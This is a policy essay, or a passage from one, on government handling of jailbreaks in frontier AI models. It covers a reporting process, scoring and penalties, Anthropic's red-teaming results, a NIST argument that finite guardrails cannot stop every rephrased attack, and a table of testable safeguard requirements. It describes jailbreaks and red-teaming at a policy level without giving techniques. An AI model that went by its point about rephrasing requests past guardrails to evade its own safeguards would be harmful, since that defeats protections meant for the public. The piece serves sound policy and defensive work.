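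A single, well-known place to send reports would be a clear improvement. Jassy's warning reached the Treasury secretary because Jassy, as Amazon's chief executive, happened to be on a call with the White House. A university researcher with the same finding would not have had that route. The June executive order makes a single place for reports harder to set up by dividing model testing among several security agencies. CNAS's proposal would at least make two of them responsible for jailbreaks.

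It makes sense for CAISI and the NSA to share the work, because the NSA knows more about real cyberattacks and CAISI knows more about testing models. But the agency that scores a jailbreak should not also decide the penalty. Otherwise, officials who already want a model withdrawn can choose a score that justifies withdrawing it.

The response should then match the severity. CNAS lists patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities and cutting off public access. Governments can also protect the likely targets. If a jailbreak makes it easier to attack hospital software, for example, officials can help hospitals update that software while the AI developer works on a fix.

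Anthropic has promised to help with parts of such a process by giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and sharing its fixes for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. These promises are voluntary and cover only Anthropic, which argues for regulation that would bind all leading developers equally.

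Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes a letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration for an "open, scientific and transparent process." They also said that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order had taken the models away from defenders for no real benefit. The request for openness would be worth meeting even if they were wrong about Fable 5, because outsiders can't learn from a decision when nobody has published the evidence for it.

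### Can a model be impossible to jailbreak?

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer is known to have built. Sacks publicly asked only for a fix to the jailbreak that Amazon had found, and Anthropic made that fix.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on a new version of its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find narrower ones. UK AISI published its automated attack the following month.

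There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every attack. People can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a finite set of rules will always miss some of them. The proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a phrasing that gets through. It could take ten minutes or ten years, so the proof doesn't rule out very good safeguards.

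A rule that a model must be impossible to jailbreak would therefore ban every capable model, or leave officials free to choose which ones to punish. A workable standard could set requirements that testers can check:

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model withstands published attacks | Run a fixed set of known techniques before release |
| New attacks cost more than the expected attacker can spend | Give skilled testers a set budget, and record their time and tools |
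| The developer deals with reports quickly | Set deadlines for reproducing and fixing a jailbreak, then have outsiders retest it |
| The safeguards leave the model useful | Limit how many harmless requests they may block |
| Officials withdraw a model only for severe jailbreaks | Publish the threshold in advance, and give the developer the evidence |

Fable 5 would probably meet the first requirement now. FAR.AI's search in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for it. The results came out in late July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they are weaker evidence about the version that the government ordered offline in June.

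The last requirement is the hardest to apply, because officials may have to act before anyone has reproduced the attack. On the evening of 11 June, they had a credible warning about a model whose own developer considered its full abilities dangerous. A short suspension could be reasonable then, if it ended automatically after, for example, three days unless an independent team had confirmed a serious jailbreak. Congress would probably need to create this power. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on laws not designed for AI models that the public uses online.
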